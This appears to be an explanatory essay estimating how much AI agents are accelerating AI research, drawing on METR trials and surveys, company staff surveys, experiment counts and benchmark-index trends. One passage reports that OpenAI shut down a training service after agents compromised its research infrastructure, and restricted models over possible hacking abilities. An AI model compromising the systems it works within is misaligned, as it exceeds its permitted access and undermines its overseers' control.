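By mid-2026, about one day in twelve contained more work than a person could do by hand in 24 hours. The first row is a poor baseline because 2% of 101 days is only two days, but the share of such days has risen about twelvefold since the third quarter of 2025. On three out of four days in the latest quarter, however, the estimated effort was still under 12 hours, which a person could have done without AI in one long day.

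For the typical change, the highest of the three models' estimates of the hours was 2.5 times the lowest, so the exact number of 24-hour days is doubtful. But the models ranked the changes by size in nearly the same order, so the upward trend is more believable than any one percentage.

Epoch AI treats its results as an upper limit on the time saved, since without AI the engineers would have built less or something simpler. The data cover work on a product, not research, and leave out anything the same people did elsewhere. They do show that the growth in code isn't all padding, because the models' estimates accounted for the difficulty of each change, not just its length.

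### The trial in which AI slowed developers down

A randomised trial can show what the same people would have achieved without AI, which line counts and effort estimates can't. METR ran one in early 2025, in the study that produced the screen recordings mentioned earlier. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

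The tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. METR reports that they overestimated the time AI saved by 40 percentage points on average.

The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. By Anthropic's account, Claude Sonnet 3.7, one of the best models at the time, could handle tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year later Claude Opus 4.6 could handle 12-hour tasks. The developers also knew their projects extremely well, which left less for AI to add, and staff at AI companies may be better at using the tools. The gap between how fast the developers thought they worked and how fast they actually worked is still more relevant. Nobody has shown that people became better judges of their own speed as the models improved, and most later estimates of productivity depend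 on such judgements.

METR started a second trial in August 2025. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. By February 2026, when METR discussed the data in a progress report, the trial had a more basic problem. Some developers would not join if they had to work without AI part of the time, and some who did join withheld tasks they didn't want to do without it.

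Withholding tasks from the trial makes AI look less useful than it is. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to an hour each and makes no difference to the others, so the ten tasks take 25 hours instead of 40, a speed-up of 1.6. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks that AI helps with, the remaining six take 21 hours with AI and 24 without, a speed-up of only about 1.1. Developers who refuse to take part probably bias the result in the same direction, since they are likely to gain the most from AI.

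Trials also cost more as AI improves. For a task like the training-job fault that Claude traced in two hours, researchers running a trial would have to pay somebody to work without AI for two or three days.

METR also notes that its trials are hard to interpret because the tasks may differ both from those developers would have chosen before AI and from those they choose now, so the results may not measure uplift on either set. Timing is also harder, because a developer who runs four agents at once can't easily say how long each task took.

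Removing AI for a whole month, instead of task by task, would avoid some of these problems. METR suggests asking people what payment they would accept to lose access, then taking it away from some of them. The employer could compare a month's results without timing individual tasks. But a frontier company might not want even a few researchers to lose their agents for that long, and the people who agreed would again be those who needed them least.

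### What staff think they gain

Trials have run into problems, so companies ask their staff for estimates instead. In March 2026, Anthropic surveyed 130 employees about Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model. The median respondent estimated that it multiplied their output by four. Anthropic thinks the real figure is somewhat lower, and cites METR's findings on overestimation.

At about the same time, METR ran its own survey of 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 87 software engineers. It tried to measure AI's effect on speed separately from its effect on the value of people's work. For speed, METR asked how long their tasks would have taken without AI, and the median answer was three times as long. One value question was how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another was how many copies of themselves, working without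 AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The median answers to the value questions ranged from 1.4 to 2.

METR gives an example of how a large speed-up can add little value. An academic spends a tenth of the week using AI to make a website that would have taken 30 times as long without it, and does the rest of the week's work as before. Without AI, all of that week's work would have taken 0.9 + 30 × 0.1 = 3.9 weeks, so the academic could truthfully report a speed-up of nearly four times, even if the website hardly mattered.

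That is almost the same as the median at Anthropic. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think about how long their current tasks would have taken without AI, rather than how much more they achieve. If so, the gain in research could be much smaller than the median of four. In a May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that an earlier staff survey gave little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions.

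METR's survey has its own weaknesses. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and they may have had unusually strong views about AI. METR looked closely at seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two of the value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff gave lower answers than any other group. METR leans slightly towards thinking that they corrected their answers because they knew about the earlier trial, which would mean that everyone else's answers are too high.

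OpenAI surveyed 101 researchers about how much staff or compute they would give up to keep their coding agents. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount. One advantage over asking about speed is that respondents have to weigh agents against something else useful, so building a trivial website with an agent wouldn't count for much.

If six people with agents produce at least as much as ten without, and a team's output is proportional to its size, each person produces at least 1.7 times as much with agents. But output may grow more slowly than headcount, because people have to coordinate and their projects overlap. If it grows with the square root of headcount, six people produce 77% of what ten do, and agents need to add only about 30% to make up the difference.

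Willingness to give up compute would be more revealing, because a team whose experiments already wait for chips should be reluctant to lose many of them, however good its agents are. Researchers who would give up a large share of their chips must think that agents help them get more out of the rest, or that labour limits them more than compute does. However, the respondents work for the company that makes the agents.

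METR asked people how much of a month's salary they would sacrifice to keep AI tools for that month, and the median answer was 29%. METR considers this weak evidence because the answers varied enormously and employers, not workers, get most of the benefit. A worker who has become twice as productive on the same salary has no reason to give up half of it to keep the tools.

Amdahl's law gives a way to check these estimates against the engineering share. If people still do the same set of tasks, a speed-up of S requires AI to take over at least 1 − 1/S of their original working time.

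| Estimate | Gain | Smallest share of the old work that AI must take over |
|---|---|---|
| METR, lowest median for value | 1.4 | 29% |
| OpenAI, 40% of headcount | 1.7 | 40% |
| METR, highest median for value | 2 | 50% |
| Anthropic, output with Mythos Preview | 4 | 75% |

The first three are quite believable, since any of them could result if engineering was half of the work at baseline and AI automated almost all of it. For Anthropic's median to be right, AI would have to do three quarters of the old work, with no human time spent on instructions or review. That is more than the 70% in the invented week, even counting the time spent watching training runs. Either AI also does a lot of work outside engineering, or people have shifted towards tasks where it helps most, or they overestimate the gain. We can't tell which from the survey, and all three could be true.

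### More experiments, and more chips to run them on

The number of experiments is a closer measure of research progress than the amount of code. OpenAI reports that experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 were at their highest since its records began in January 2025. The number rose as Codex spread among its researchers, but OpenAI says its available compute also grew significantly over the period.

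If each experimenter has twice as many chips and experiments stay the same size, the number of experiments can double with no help from agents. Without knowing how much compute each experiment used, we can't separate the effect of more chips from the effect of agents.

The record also came in an unusual month. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the service with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model improves by trial and error) on the latest models it intended to release. On 7 August, it further restricted work on its Astra models because of their possible hacking abilities.

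In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop, so the total fell by about 2%. If experiments on the other models were smaller, the same chips could have run more of them, raising the experiment count without increasing the amount of research. OpenAI doesn't say whether this contributed to the August record.

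The episode is more informative about compute. Researchers found other uses for most of the chips within a week, which suggests that they already had plenty of experiments waiting. One of Forethought's interviewees described a similar backlog in 2024.

A better measure would be the number of experiments per chip-hour at a fixed size, or the time from proposing an experiment to getting a result that someone uses. Neither would show whether the experiments were worth running.

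### How fast the models improve

The most direct test is whether the models are improving faster. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, so researchers can compare models even when no single test suits all of them. Anthropic has its own version, AECI, which METR used in the assessment it published in November 2026 after working at the company for eleven weeks.

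Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the data. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

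The 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues attributed to AI alone fits METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, since 2^0.8 is about 1.7. Applying the same share to the all-developer figure of 1.4 would put AI's contribution at about 1.3-fold.

According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the obvious alternative explanation, doesn't account for the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Outsiders can't properly check either conclusion because of Anthropic's redactions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, which one would need to judge whether compute will soon hold the company back.

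The shape of the curve is also debatable. Mowshowitz says one could argue, from Anthropic's released models alone, that progress jumped once with Claude Mythos and otherwise continued at the same rate. Including the unreleased models makes that hard to defend. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that the data also fit a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. On that reading, part of the apparent lasting acceleration was a one-time jump.

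Another objection, from nostalgebraist in a November 2026 comment on the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), accepts that the slope changed but disputes the cause. In 2024, OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Frontier progress roughly doubled in speed. Epoch AI puts the pace since then at 14 points a year on the ECI, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Nobody credited coding agents with the speedup, since they were not good enough at the time.

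Anthropic's scores showed no such acceleration in 2024, but their rate of improvement rose by about the same factor in late 2025. If agents had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the industry's fastest models should now be improving at four times the original rate. Instead, each company seems to have sped up once. Nostalgebraist therefore asks why Anthropic's acceleration isn't simply the gain from reasoning training, arriving a year later than at OpenAI.

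METR thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, and that AI has become the main cause since then. For both to be true, AI's contribution must have grown just as the other causes faded, while the total rate stayed about the same. That is possible, and with so few models on the graph, a slope that changed halfway might still look straight, but it would be something of a coincidence.

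OpenAI's progress might help settle the matter. Its researchers also use agents heavily, so if agents nearly double the pace of research, OpenAI's models should have started improving faster a second time. The public scores show no obvious second change, which is evidence against a large effect, though perhaps not very strong evidence. Before June 2026, agents at OpenAI still ran for less time in total than people worked, and a better research process takes months to produce a better model. The company's November report has a section on its own ECI results, and steeper growth after the summer would fit METR's explanation much better than nostalgebraist's.

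Anthropic's own estimates of the speedup from AI were already close to a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August the company told the public AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version of the same document had a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one indicator in it implied 1.97. The agreement between METR and Anthropic is only mildly reassuring, because they were looking at much of the same data.

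The number matters partly because Anthropic has made it a threshold in its safety policy. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company counts progress as dramatically accelerated once capabilities are improving twice as fast as in their fastest sustained period before AI contributed much, and the automation of research is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The policy doesn't require AI to account for the whole doubling, so Anthropic could cross the threshold even if agents had made research only 1.7 times as fast.

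Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a much smaller speed-up for 2026, between 1.15 and 1.3 times. A gap this large is a reason to take the new evidence seriously and also to check it for mistakes.

An index of benchmark scores can also rise faster than a model's usefulness. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the task length predicted from models' ECI scores with the length the models managed on real research work inside OpenAI. At an 80% success rate, the predicted length was 33 times the actual length. From June to October, the actual length also grew much more slowly than benchmark-based forecasts.

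Naam's comparison doesn't directly contradict METR, since METR limits its main conclusion to well-specified tasks, and Naam used hardly any data from Anthropic. Models can also improve twice as fast even if their practical ability starts low. But if their performance on messy work improves more slowly than their benchmark scores, a doubling on the index means the next generation of agents can do less than twice as much for researchers.

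### How much a partial speed-up could explain

A rough calculation can test whether automated engineering could have made progress 1.7 times as fast. It starts with the labour saved in the earlier example, in which engineering took 60% of the time and became ten times as fast. It then converts that saving into progress using Forethought's interviews, which imply that each doubling of research labour speeds up progress by between 7% and 36%.

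| How engineering combines with other work | Speed-up in labour | Progress at 7% per doubling | Progress at 36% per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tasks, with time for review | 1.6 | 1.05 | 1.2 |
| Same tasks, no review | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Some substitution (σ = 0.5) | 2.9 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | 4.0 | 1.1 | 1.9 |

At 7% per doubling, which was already hard to reconcile with the 1.7-fold figure, these labour savings can't explain even a gain of 1.3.

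If each doubling of labour raises output by 36%, the lower estimate of 1.3 falls between the first two rows. A partial speed-up of a fixed set of tasks is enough to explain it, and ideas and experiment choice could be as scarce as before. The higher estimate of 1.7 needs a labour speed-up of about 3.3. On a fixed set of tasks, agents would have to take over at least 70% of the original work and leave people nothing to review. The higher estimate is easier to explain if researchers can replace some of their thinking with extra engineering, or if agents have also started to help choose and interpret experiments.

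The eightfold growth in code doesn't distinguish between these rows, because people can produce more code in all of them. The record number of experiments doesn't help much either while compute is growing. The surveys are consistent with nearly the whole range. A company could narrow that range by reporting how many hours its researchers now spend on engineering and on checking agents, and how much compute each experiment uses, for the same months in which it measures its models' progress.
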